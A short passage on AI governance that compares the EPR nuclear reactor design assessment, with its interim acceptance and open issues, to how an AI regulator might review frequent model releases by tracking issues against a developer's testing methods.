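The regulators gave the EPR reactor design interim acceptance in December 2011 with 31 issues still open, and final acceptance a year later. An AI regulator could also publish a list of open issues, but releasing a model provisionally would be riskier than provisionally accepting a reactor design. Nobody could start safety-related construction of the EPR's nuclear parts while issues remained open, whereas a model would be widely available from the first day unless the developer released it only to a small group.

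The EPR assessment took more than five years. A company that releases a model every two months would release 30 in that time, so an AI regulator couldn't examine each design in the same depth. But it could raise an issue against the testing method instead of the model. If a developer used the same faulty software to test its next model, the issue would still be open, and the reviewer wouldn't have to prove the fault again.
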